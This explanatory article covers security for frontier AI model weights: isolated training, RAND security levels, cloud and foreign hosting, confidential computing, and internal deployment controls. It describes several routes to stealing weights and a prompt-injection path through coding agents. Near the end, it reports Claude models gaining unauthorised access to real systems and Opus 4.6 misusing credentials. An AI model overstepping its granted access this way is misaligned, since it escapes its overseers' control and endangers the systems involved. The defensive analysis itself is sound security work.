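# Connected inference and internal deployment as the weak point of isolated AI training

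## Isolated training and the objection to it

Isolated training means training an AI model on a cluster of computers with no network connection to the outside, mainly to prevent theft of the finished model. Security researchers recommend it for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, because a foreign intelligence service might spend years and a great deal of money trying to steal one. The objection is that a model is only useful when someone runs it, and most people who use a frontier model reach it over the internet. The machines that answer them need a copy of the model that the isolated cluster is meant to protect.

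### Weights, training and inference

A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine how it responds to any input. The weights are stored in ordinary files. In SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, the security researchers Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav write that a model often has billions of them and sometimes trillions. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the American think tank RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) chose weights as the asset to defend because whoever holds them can use the model almost without restraint. The developer's filters and usage logs do not apply to a stolen copy.

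Computers commonly store each model weight in one or two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights fills one or two terabytes, about as much as a well-equipped laptop can hold. RAND (2024) put the frontier models of that time in the terabytes and expected later ones to be substantially larger. This size makes theft harder. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation. Moving that much data out of a building unnoticed is also harder than moving a document.

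Once the files are out, though, the thief's costs are small. RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and an attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

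Training feeds enormous amounts of data through a model and repeatedly adjusts its weights, while inference runs the trained model, with its weights fixed, to produce answers. A training cluster could in principle be loaded with data and then run for months without an outside connection. Inference usually serves people elsewhere who want an answer within seconds. The two also suit different hardware. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* lists chips, networks, power and response time among the differences between frontier training and high-volume inference.

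Other valuable secrets have much less of this problem, or none. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI compared weights with the master keys behind website security and with cryptocurrency "cold wallets". Owners can keep both offline. OpenAI argued that weights have to be on machines that users can reach, because nearly all of their benefit to society comes from online use.

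RAND lists five places where weights need protection: the training cluster, the research environment where staff modify and study trained models, internal deployment (the developer's use of the model for its own work), the public service that customers' software calls, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Isolated training covers only the first, or the first two if the researchers also work inside the isolated cluster.

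### What an air gap is

The strict form of isolation is an air gap. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* defines an air-gapped computer as one with no wired or wireless link to other systems. Data crosses the gap only when a person copies it to a device such as a USB drive and carries it over.

Specialists still argue about the term "air gap". *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022), a message to a mailing list of the industry forum for website certificates, quotes a proposal to add "or wirelessly" to an established definition that mentioned only physical connections. OpenAI accepts that separating networks is a powerful control, but objects more broadly that "airgap" is underspecified and plays down the compromises involved when the system is a connected AI service. It prefers what it calls flexible network isolation, in which the most sensitive systems can work without internet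 access while administrators keep a carefully designed way to reach them.

An air gap protects model weights only while they stay on the isolated machines. Once someone copies them to a connected machine, that copy has whatever protection that machine offers.

### RAND's five security levels

Most people in the field use the scale from the 2024 RAND report to describe how well a developer protects its weights. Each level, from SL1 to SL5, corresponds to a class of attacker.

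| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
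| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders at SL3 have far less money and skill than a syndicate, but they already have access. At SL4 and SL5, the attackers also have state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the top states can mount an SL4-type operation more than a hundred times a year, but an SL5-type operation only a handful of times.

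The definition of SL5, the highest level, is more cautious than those of the four lower levels. A system at any of the lower levels "can likely thwart" its attackers or most of their efforts, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the operations aimed at it.

RAND attached a list of measures to each level, and each list includes the measures for all lower levels. SL2 includes gathering all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems. SL3 adds software interfaces that let staff use the weights but make them hard to copy. SL4 moves critical protections into hardware, and SL5 adds storing the weights on a completely isolated network. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously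 hinder a top-priority state operation.

Nevo and colleagues wrote in the 2024 report that protecting models that interact with the internet against the most capable attackers "is currently not feasible", and they thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. Even the SL5 list keeps weights in complete network isolation "except for production use", meaning when the model is serving its users, and RAND added that supporting production models at SL5 would need more research and development. Two years later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that developers could build SL5 inference facilities with existing technology if they accepted limited connectivity. This revises the 2024 judgement but does not overturn it, because a facility with limited connectivity is not an ordinary internet service.

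### The objection

The case against relying on isolated training starts from that exception for production use. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. A thief needs only one complete copy of the weights, from any machine or group of machines that holds one.
2. A model is useful only if someone runs it, and running it requires a complete copy where the work happens.
3. Most of that running happens on machines connected to outside networks.
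4. Connected machines are easier to steal from than isolated ones.
5. So once a model is in use, the isolated training cluster does not set the level of protection. The easiest copy to steal does.

An attacker needs only one copy of the weights because they are files. Copying them leaves the original in place, so the developer may not even notice the theft. RAND left open whether part of a model's weights would be useful to an attacker. If it would, theft would be easier and the objection stronger.

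AI developers ordinarily sell access to useful models over the internet. RAND's working assumption was that common uses require the model to be available online nearly all the time. A developer could serve a model only inside buildings with no outside network connection, but it would be selling a different product to different customers.

The best numbers on how much an air gap helps are the ratings that Nevo and colleagues gathered for 38 methods of attack, on a scale from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5 (highly feasible). For a standard state operation, the kind SL4 should stop, gaining digital access to an air-gapped network rates 2, while exploiting an additional, less secure copy of the data rates 5. For a top-priority state operation, the ratings are 4 and 5 respectively. An air gap therefore seems to help most against standard state operations and less against top-priority ones.

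These ratings only partly fit the objection. They are rounded impressions of expert opinion about single steps in an attack, and they assume a victim with the defences of an average technology company (plus an air gap, where the attack is on one). By "additional copies" RAND mostly meant neglected ones, such as backups, a researcher's temporary copy, or checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights left over from training. One of its examples is Uber, whose attackers found user data in database backups kept outside the main production system. A serving fleet is the set of machines that hold the weights to answer requests. A developer knows where those machines are and can guard them, so a rating of 5 for forgotten copies does not apply to a well-run fleet. RAND's general point still applies, which is that weights remain open to theft if less secure copies exist, however comprehensive the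 security is elsewhere.

The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds. In an invented example, an attacker has a 20 percent chance of stealing the weights from the serving fleet and an independent 20 percent chance of stealing them from a connected training cluster. The chance that the attacker succeeds somewhere is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8), or 36 percent. If isolating the training cluster cuts the chance of theft there to 1 percent, the total falls to 1 − (0.99 × 0.8), or about 21 percent. That is a real improvement, but further protecting the training cluster cannot bring the total below 20 percent. If instead any attack that works on one site would also work on the other, the total was only 20 percent to begin with, and isolating the cluster does not reduce it. The objection is strongest in this last case, and an attacker who has found a flaw in software used at both sites is close to it.

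### What the objection does not claim

The argument concerns only the theft of a full copy of the weights after deployment, so it doesn't make isolated training pointless in general.

Guarding the serving machines does not prevent sabotage during training. An attacker who can reach the training cluster might alter the weights or poison the training data, and every copy made afterwards would carry the damage. RAND's 2024 report left the integrity of models outside its scope, so its levels do not measure protection against tampering. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), an early draft of a detailed standard for the top level, does include sabotage among the threats.

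The objection does not cover know-how either. A new training technique can leak in a conversation or from a glimpsed screen, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, stress that such knowledge is hard to protect with the centralised measures that suit weights. Isolating a cluster may help contain some of it, and the argument about copies has no bearing on that. The objection also leaves out distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the original's answers. Distillation does not require the weights, so securing either site does little to prevent it.

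### The reply

Defenders of isolated training can grant that one copy is enough for a thief and still resist the conclusion. Their best case looks at what each kind of machine exposes, and when:

1. Until the developer copies the weights out, the training cluster holds the only complete copies, and its isolation does set the level of protection.
2. The training cluster also holds things that serving machines do not need, such as training code, training data and unfinished versions of the model.
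3. Serving is a narrow job. Requests go in and answers come out, and no user needs to read the weights.
4. A developer can therefore make the weights hard to copy from serving machines, even while those machines stay connected.
5. So isolated training protects some things that secure serving cannot, and connected serving need not cancel the benefit.

The claim that serving a model requires only a narrow interface has good support. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require free read access to its full weights, and recommends developing hardware that would hold the weights and offer only an interface for inference. The recommendation is modeled on the hardware security module, a device that banks and certificate issuers use to sign or decrypt data on request without releasing the secret key it holds. A large model is much harder to enclose this way, because the device has to perform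 the whole computation inside, at speed, rather than a brief operation with a short key.

Some protections for connected inference exist in early form. OpenAI described processors that could keep weights encrypted until they are loaded and decrypt them only on authorised chips. This would apply confidential computing, which shields data from the machine's owner during processing. OpenAI also warned in 2024 that the technology was nascent and that earlier versions on ordinary processors had had vulnerabilities. Another option is to cap how much data can leave a facility, which RAND's experts argued about heatedly. Some thought caps would be extremely useful and barely disturb legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and ruin legitimate use.

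The value of the early period of exclusive custody depends on how soon the developer copies the weights to a connected cluster. If the weights stay isolated for months after training, isolation protects them while a theft would give a rival something nobody else has. If engineers copy them out within days, there is almost no such period, although the code and the unfinished versions of the model remain isolated.

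Whether serving can be hardened depends on the attacker. Hardening it against a criminal syndicate is plausible by RAND's account, since the SL3 measures require no air gap. The claim that it can be hardened against a top-priority state operation conflicts with the 2024 judgement about internet-connected models. Defending that claim requires either better hardware than existed in 2024 or serving machines with much less connectivity than most customers are used to.

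## How a finished model spreads, and onto whose machines

Training ends with a set of files on one cluster. Once a developer sells a model widely, working copies of those files sit in the memory of thousands of processors, many of them in other companies' buildings. How much isolated training protects the model depends on who handles the files between training and deployment, what form the files are in, and who could read them.

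### From the last checkpoint to the running copies

A hypothetical model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight. The table shows what happens to it in an ordinary deployment without special hardware protection.

| Step | Where the weights are | Who or what can read them in usable form |
|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | Storage attached to the training cluster | The training software, its engineers, storage administrators |
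| Master copy | Long-term storage, often encrypted | Any account or program that can fetch the file and use its key |
| Serving version | A smaller file in a coarser number format | The conversion software and the staff who test the result |
| Transfer | Network links or physical disks | Whoever holds the key at either end (anyone on the route, if the file travels unencrypted) |
| Loading | The host computer's memory, then the accelerator's | The serving software and anyone who controls the host's operating system |
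| Running replica | Accelerator memory | The same people and programs, plus anyone who can attack the hardware directly |

Copies of a model accumulate before training ends. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the American standards agency NIST, describe clusters so dense that hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. One failed machine can halt a weeks-long run, so the training software saves checkpoints frequently and restarts from the latest one. A checkpoint from the last days of training is nearly as good as the final model, so a developer who guards only the final model leaves close substitutes unprotected.

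The master copy usually goes into object storage, which Guo and Tomlinson call the backbone of storage in AI data centres. Object storage has no folders and only two basic operations, putting an object in and getting it out. This makes it fast and cheap at enormous scale, but it also means that a thief may need only stolen login credentials to request the file. If the file is encrypted, the thief also needs the key. But every system that loads the model must be able to get that key, so the developer has to control those systems as tightly as the file.

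Before serving a model, engineers often convert its weights to a coarser number format, a step known as quantisation. AI chips have moved to 16 bits per number and increasingly to 8, which saves memory traffic and electricity. The invented model takes up two terabytes at 16 bits, one at 8 and half a terabyte at 4. The quantised model is still complete, though usually a little less accurate than the original. It tends to be the version held on the serving machines, and it is a better target for a thief because it takes half or a quarter of the time to move and is ready to run.

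Next the files have to reach the sites that will run them, and this requires a fast path. A connection of 100 megabits per second, typical of a good home line, takes about 22 hours to carry one terabyte. At 100 gigabits per second, it takes 80 seconds. A developer who often updates models at many sites will want a speed closer to the second. Data centres have dedicated machines, called data transfer nodes, that move large files between outside storage and the fast storage inside.

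A serving site needs this speed only for incoming data, because it receives terabytes of weights but sends out mostly text. The training site needs it only for outgoing data, and only when a new version is ready. Ordinary network links are fast both ways, so unless the operator restricts it, the link that delivers the weights to a serving site could also be used to copy them out. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security centres can limit the rate at their incoming and outgoing gateways. An operator can also move the weights on physical media instead of over a network. Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard requires encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for the capped link out of a weight enclave, the innermost isolated network where the weights are stored.

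Encryption cannot protect the weights in the usual way once they are loaded, because an accelerator needs their actual values to multiply them by the user's input. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, considers homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it. It concludes that these methods are not mature enough for inference at this scale and speed. The weights are therefore unencrypted on every machine that runs the model. On an ordinary server, they pass through the host computer's memory, where an administrator with full control of the operating system can read them. Debugging tools that dump an accelerator's memory can also expose them.

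The weights also stay in memory for as long as the model is in service. An accelerator may have to read them again for each token it produces, which is why manufacturers package very fast memory with the chip. A thief therefore doesn't have to catch the weights at a particular moment, as they would with a password that someone types once a day.

A large model rarely fits on one chip. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, the one-terabyte version needs at least five, and an eight-chip server would hold it and leave 600 gigabytes for conversations in progress. Those eight chips form a replica, a complete copy of the model that can answer requests on its own. Someone who controls the server gets the whole model, rather than the roughly one-eighth held in a single chip's memory.

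A gateway passes each user's request to a server with room for it, and the operator starts more replicas when traffic grows. A fleet of 80,000 accelerators, at eight per replica, would hold 10,000 complete copies of the model. If the servers are identical and share the same security and staff, an attack that fails on one will usually fail on the next, so a thief does not get 10,000 independent chances. Copies add more risk when they are under different management, on different hardware or in another country, because each new arrangement brings its own people and its own mistakes.

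### Training that needs a serving fleet of its own

So far the path has run one way, from a training cluster to serving machines. Reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores, turns it into a loop:

1. Machines that run inference produce large numbers of trial answers with the current weights.
2. A checker scores the answers, for example by running the model's code against tests.
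3. Training machines adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.
4. The new weights go back to the machines that produce the answers, and the cycle repeats.

The first step is inference and uses the same kind of software as a public chatbot. But the weights keep changing, so the fast path has to carry new versions repeatedly during training.

*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, gives figures for a model about the size of the invented one. Moonshot used the same machines alternately for answering and training. Each machine needed only its own part of the new weights, but in each round Moonshot broadcast the full set across the cluster because this kept the system simpler. A complete update of the trillion-weight model took less than 30 seconds. At one byte per weight, that is more than 33 gigabytes per second, which is easy enough inside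 a modern cluster but very hard between distant ones.

Prime Intellect, an American company, tried the distant version in *INTELLECT-2* (2025). It trained a much smaller model, with 32 billion weights, while contributors' machines around the world, connected over the internet, generated the trial answers. Sending out each new version took 14 minutes on average, and the system tolerated the delay by letting machines work with slightly outdated weights. At the same speed, a terabyte would take nearly four hours. Prime Intellect did not need to worry about theft, because it planned to publish the weights. The experiment shows that a developer does not have to keep the machines that generate answers next to the ones that train the model, and a company short of computing power might prefer to use part of its serving fleet for this work.

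This complicates the best case for isolated training, in which the training cluster holds the only complete copies of the model until the developer releases them. With reinforcement learning, that case requires the machines that generate the trial answers to be inside the isolated cluster too. A developer who generates them on connected servers will have exported a nearly finished model many times before the final checkpoint exists. Moonshot's method of sharing machines between training and generating answers would need little change to work inside an air gap, although the isolated cluster would need to be large enough for both jobs.

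Spreading the work over several isolated sites is harder. Thiergart and colleagues warn that training across sites may be infeasible under their limits on outbound data, and list this as an open question. They speculatively suggest one arrangement, in which sites exchange updates on physical media once a day, or about 30 times a month. A method that normally uses fresh weights after every batch of answers would have to change considerably to work with so few exchanges, and the draft has no experiment testing whether the resulting model would be as good.

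### How much of the computing is inference

In the best company-level estimate, inference accounted for about 40 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, worked from financial figures reported by the news site The Information. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch took to mean all computing for research and development. Revenue was $4.5 billion with a gross margin of 40 percent, so Epoch assigned the other 60 percent of revenue, $2.7 billion, to inference.

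Both numbers are rough because they rest on the company's optimistic year-end projections. The split also reflects how Anthropic classified its spending, not which machines held the weights. If it counted generating trial answers for reinforcement learning as training, as seems natural, the $4.1 billion includes spending on machines that were running inference. It may also include the machines that staff used to test models. The share of accelerators that held a usable copy of some recent model was therefore probably above 40 percent, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

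The remaining spending doesn't all go to one large training cluster either. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs took a small share of research and development computing at all three. Much of the rest goes to experiments, many of them with models that aren't worth much effort to steal. A developer that isolated only the final run would air-gap a modest share of its machines.

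Industry-wide estimates of how AI's energy use divides between training and inference differ. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) collects three. The International Energy Agency wrote in 2026 that AI's energy use had "shifted decisively from training to inference". The consultancy McKinsey projected in December 2025 that inference would not overtake training in energy demand until 2027. The Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI thought in August 2025 that the trend was unclear, because higher demand might also lead companies to train larger models. The two later estimates agree that energy use is shifting towards inference, but they cover all kinds of AI, so neither gives inference's share at a frontier developer.

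Whatever share of computing goes to inference, the absolute amount is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch also estimated that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task with tools, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. This estimate measures what the installed chips could do, not how much people used them. Still, if inference kept a constant share of a budget growing at that pace, many more machines would hold weights in memory each year.

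### Rented machines and foreign sites

Most of those machines do not belong to the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Google is the main exception among leading developers, since it owns data centres.

Renting can take two forms. In the simpler one, the developer leases servers and storage and runs its own inference software on them. In the other, the cloud company sells access to the model through its own service, such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, to customers who may never deal with the developer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may lack operational control over the machines behind such services. Epoch raises this as an accounting problem, because the developer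 cannot move those chips to research. It also matters for security, because another company's engineers may run some of the machines that serve the model day to day.

Some AI developers rent computing hardware from competitors. According to the investment site inter.capital, which cites a SpaceX share-offering document from May 2026, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for access to SpaceX's Colossus clusters, under a contract that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. SpaceX has its own frontier AI laboratory, so using the clusters for either training or serving would put Anthropic's weights on a rival's hardware. According to the same page, Anthropic uses three chip families, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. This protects it from a chip shortage but also gives it more systems to secure, because each family needs its own serving software and often its own version of the weights.

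Other customers may share the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson warn of breakout attacks, in which a customer escapes from a rented virtual machine and reaches the underlying computer or another customer's memory. A developer can reduce this danger by renting whole machines or buildings, but still depends on the provider's staff and management software.

It is hard to say how many sites hold the weights of a leading model. Developers and clouds publish the regions where customers can use a model, but each region is a group of data centres in one area. A cloud may spread a region's replicas over several buildings, or serve its customers from machines in another region. The lists do show that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude, the first two across many regions. Copies are therefore hosted by at least three companies, not counting any machines that Anthropic rents for its own service.

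Some of the sites are abroad. Brookings, an American think tank, explains that companies place inference near users because it shortens delays and lowers the cost of bandwidth, while training can happen almost anywhere. Delay from distance matters little for long answers. A signal in optical fibre travels 10,000 kilometres and back in about a tenth of a second, which is unnoticeable when a model reasons for half a minute. It matters more for voice conversation or for code completion as someone types. Companies also build abroad because foreign governments offer cheap energy, quick permits and investment, and because some countries require companies to keep data within their borders.

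Hosting a model abroad adds the host government to the parties who might reach the weights. That government may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates, and even close allies have their own intelligence interests. Foreign sites can also be physically attacked. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East, breaking structures and cutting power, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. Such an attack interrupts service but doesn't give anyone a copy of the weights, so the host government's legal powers and the local staff matter more for theft. Brookings argues that the United States should decide which workloads can go to which countries and on what conditions, and does not regard foreign hosting as unacceptable in itself.

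### The dispute over Anthropic's commitments

In November 2025, an argument about rented machines grew into a dispute over whether Anthropic was keeping its word. The company's published Responsible Scaling Policy ties its safeguards to its models' abilities. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised that at the level called ASL-3 it would be highly protected against most attackers who tried to steal the weights, and it listed "corporate espionage teams" among those attackers.

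Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought the company could not meet that promise on other people's hardware. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, began from the principle that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Customers can use Claude in many Amazon and Google regions, and Microsoft had just joined them, so all three companies have the weights in ordinary data centres.
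2. A senior executive at one of them could order a team to take the weights, and the team would have nearly unlimited physical access. It could alter the access logs, or direct a new copy of the model to a machine of its choosing.
3. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without great difficulty.
4. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams and was therefore probably in breach.

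The first two steps are reasonable inferences from public facts, although nobody outside the companies knows what access the contracts allow. The argument depends most on the third step, which has the least support. Habryka read the recommendations in the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic as a sign that the data centres Anthropic used did not yet follow them. This is weak evidence at best, since a company may publish a design it has already partly adopted. According to the paper, Amazon built its Nitro servers to prevent access by its own operators, and a third party verified this. Such controls make it hard for a lone technician to misuse a login, but they offer less assurance against Amazon itself, which designed them and whose leadership might want to bypass them.

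Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under Habryka's post that the company applied its ASL-3 protections to every deployment environment, including clouds, and had made no exceptions, but he could not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, argued instead that the attack Habryka described was outside the policy's scope. An update of 14 May 2025 had excluded "sophisticated insiders", and Karnofsky counted people with authorised access at a cloud partner among them. Clinton later pointed to the same update.

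Habryka and Karnofsky then disagreed about who counted as an "insider". Anthropic had defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had standing access, or could request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights". Habryka said that everyone consulted had taken insiders to be Anthropic's own people, and that including staff at the companies whose machines it used would raise the number of people excluded from perhaps 50 or 100 to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky answered that official US guidance on insider threats supported the wider meaning, and doubted that thousands of people at those companies had authorised access to the weights. When Habryka objected that the definition covered access to *systems*, Karnofsky admitted having read it as authorised access to the weights themselves, and could not explain the wording.

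That concession helps Habryka more than Anthropic. If insiders are only the few people with authorised access to the weights, then the exclusion for insiders does not cover a data centre manager who can walk up to the machine, and Anthropic had to be able to stop that manager. If everyone with access to the machine is an insider, Anthropic kept its promise, but the promise covered much less than most readers supposed. Karnofsky's remaining defence was that people who can reach the machines without authorised access would probably find it hard to extract the weights, though Karnofsky was not personally confident of this.

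They also disagreed about whether anyone would try to steal the weights. Karnofsky doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners. He thought the main danger from models of that generation came from terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and that existing security would mostly keep them out. Habryka estimated a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6 percent chance that one of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, comparing the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. These numbers are one person's guesses, but they show that Habryka was complaining about a broken commitment rather than predicting a theft. The post adds that hosting the weights this way was not especially reckless.

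Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2. During the exchange, Karnofsky had said that the next version should clarify or revise the point, and he doubted that such a detailed policy had been a good idea. A better definition can settle what Anthropic has promised, but it doesn't change who has physical access to the machines.

Habryka's starting principle therefore matters more than the verdict on the policy, and it applies even if no executive is treacherous. A foreign intelligence service that recruits a cloud technician, or breaks into the cloud's management software, gets whatever access the provider has, including any access to the weights. The principle fails only if the provider cannot read the weights on its own machines.

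### What confidential computing would change

Confidential computing is an attempt to bring that about. It relies mainly on the trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, which is a part of the machine whose memory the hardware closes to everything outside it, including the operating system. The hardware also switches off debugging tools inside the enclave and can produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software is running there.

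Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a developer could use this to deploy a model on a rented server without sharing it with the owner. In outline:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the provider only the encrypted file.
2. The rented machine starts the inference software in an enclave, and the hardware measures that software and signs the result.
3. A key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with the version the developer approved.
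4. If they match, the service releases the key to the enclave, which decrypts the weights and begins to answer requests.

An administrator who copies the file from storage or takes over the operating system gets nothing usable. If someone alters the inference software to leak the weights, its measurement changes and the key service does not release the key. The last two rows of the table above would then list only the approved software and anyone who can defeat the hardware.

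The accelerator complicates the design because it is a separate device from the host's main processor, and the weights have to cross between them. In the cleanest version, the accelerator has its own enclave. The weights arrive encrypted, the accelerator decrypts them in its private memory, and the host passes along data it cannot read. A second version uses two enclaves. The one on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the one on the accelerator, so a break in either exposes them. If the accelerator has no enclave features, or the operator does not use them, engineers can attach it to the main processor's enclave as an extension.

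In every version, the developer must still trust the provider to keep the hardware's signing key secret and to measure the software honestly. Someone with that key could forge an attestation and have the weights delivered to an unprotected machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design also doesn't cover the handling of weights outside inference or the connections between accelerators, both of which matter for a large model. An insecure backup can expose the weights even if inference is secure. A model that needs eight chips constantly sends intermediate results between them, and its weights may travel over the same links during loading.

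Thiergart and colleagues compared current commercial accelerators with what SL5 would require and found several gaps. On Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia's data centre chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on an enclave in the host's main processor rather than on the accelerator itself. An attacker who breaks that enclave may therefore also get past the accelerator's protection, and the host runs far more varied software than the accelerator does.

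Their next gap, which bears directly on Habryka's scenario, is that chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats their commercial products should withstand. Confidential computing as sold today can give real protection against a remote intruder or a curious administrator, but the makers do not promise that it will stop a team with tools, time and the building owner's permission. RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 do include protection against physical attack. The draft standard would add tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the computing cores and the accelerator's memory, and would encrypt the links between chips. The chip could respond to tampering by erasing its secrets.

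An accelerator runs a long series of small operations, and even if each one has been checked and approved, a compromised host might run them in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and find no protection against it in current products. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator's firmware verifies the order of tasks, and the developer does not have to trust the host's processor. Alternatively, a developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or in combination. This needs no help from the chip maker but makes the inference software harder to write and change. The other missing protections have to be built into the chip, which takes years, so a developer who wants them in a rented fleet must persuade the manufacturer while the chip is still being designed.

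## Internal use before release and without release

A new model's first users are usually the developer's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as it had done with its other frontier models. Copies of the weights therefore reach inference machines before the launch, so the period in which only the training cluster holds them is shorter than the gap between the end of training and the launch. The company also runs some models internally every day and never sells them.

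### What staff do with an unreleased model

Coding is the most visible internal use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that AI models write 80 percent of Anthropic's code. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier. This does not mean that progress was eight times as fast, but a developer whose models write this much of its code will use its best model internally while it prepares a launch.

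Models also write training data for their successors and score trial answers during reinforcement learning. Staff have to run a model before release to find out what it can do. Outside contractors talk to the model and rate its answers, and the developer trains on those ratings.

| Use | What it connects the model to | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Staff laptops, code repositories, internal tools | Answers |
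| Agents working unattended | Computing clusters, internal tools, selected websites | Answers, and permission to run commands |
| Generating training data | Data pipelines and storage | Answers in bulk |
| Evaluation | Outside testers' systems, sometimes the open web | Usually answers |
| Contractor feedback | Data-labelling companies and their workers | Answers |
| Fine-tuning, or studying the model's inner workings | Research clusters | Weights |

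These connections sometimes reach further than anyone intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A third party had misconfigured its evaluation environment, which left the models connected to the internet. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that models had this unintended access 141,006 times. The models sent commands over the connection, and Anthropic's account does not mention any weights leaving.

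### Answers on the laptop, weights on the server

Only the last row of the table requires the weights themselves. When an engineer uses a coding agent, the work is divided like this:

1. A program on the engineer's laptop sends the request, with the relevant code, to an inference server.
2. The server, which holds the weights, sends back text, such as an edit or a command to run.
3. The program on the laptop carries out the command with the engineer's permissions and sends the result to the server.
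4. The exchange repeats until the task is finished.

Someone who takes over an employee's laptop can read the code and query the model until the company cuts off the account, but the model's weights, a two-terabyte file, are not stored there. The model's answers still have some value, since a rival can use them for distillation, but collecting them takes repeated queries, which the developer can block.

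One person's credentials can give both kinds of access. An engineer who uses the model for coding may also have permission to log in to a research cluster that holds the weights, and an agent working under that engineer's account may be able to log in too. Anthropic found that most staff who used Claude Code, its coding agent, let it change code and run simple commands without asking. Some of the company's more autonomous agents ran in sandboxes, which limit what a program can access, but others did not. In very rare cases, Opus 4.6 used login credentials in ways the user had not intended. An outsider might exploit the agent's access by planting instructions in a web page or code library that it reads. Whether that would endanger the weights depends on what the engineer's account is permitted to do and what other safeguards are in place.

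### The February controls

An appendix to the February report lists ten of those checks. Several restrict how an ordinary staff account can reach the weights. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights, and only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to the systems that contain them. Staff prove their identity with hardware keys, which a fake login page cannot capture. Users of powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The system rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even if a thief has stolen valid credentials.

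Anthropic also restricts employee devices to pre-approved software. It separates networks of different sensitivity, limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, and prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its perimeter. A central system collects logs and checks them for unusual activity.

Together these controls would defeat a thief who had only a stolen password. They are less reassuring against someone who remotely controls an authorised engineer's approved laptop, because that person's requests come from the right device in the right place. Protection then depends mostly on the second approver, the network barriers and the cap on outgoing data. The rule about pre-approved software probably also helps less than it used to, since a coding agent is approved software that writes and runs new code.

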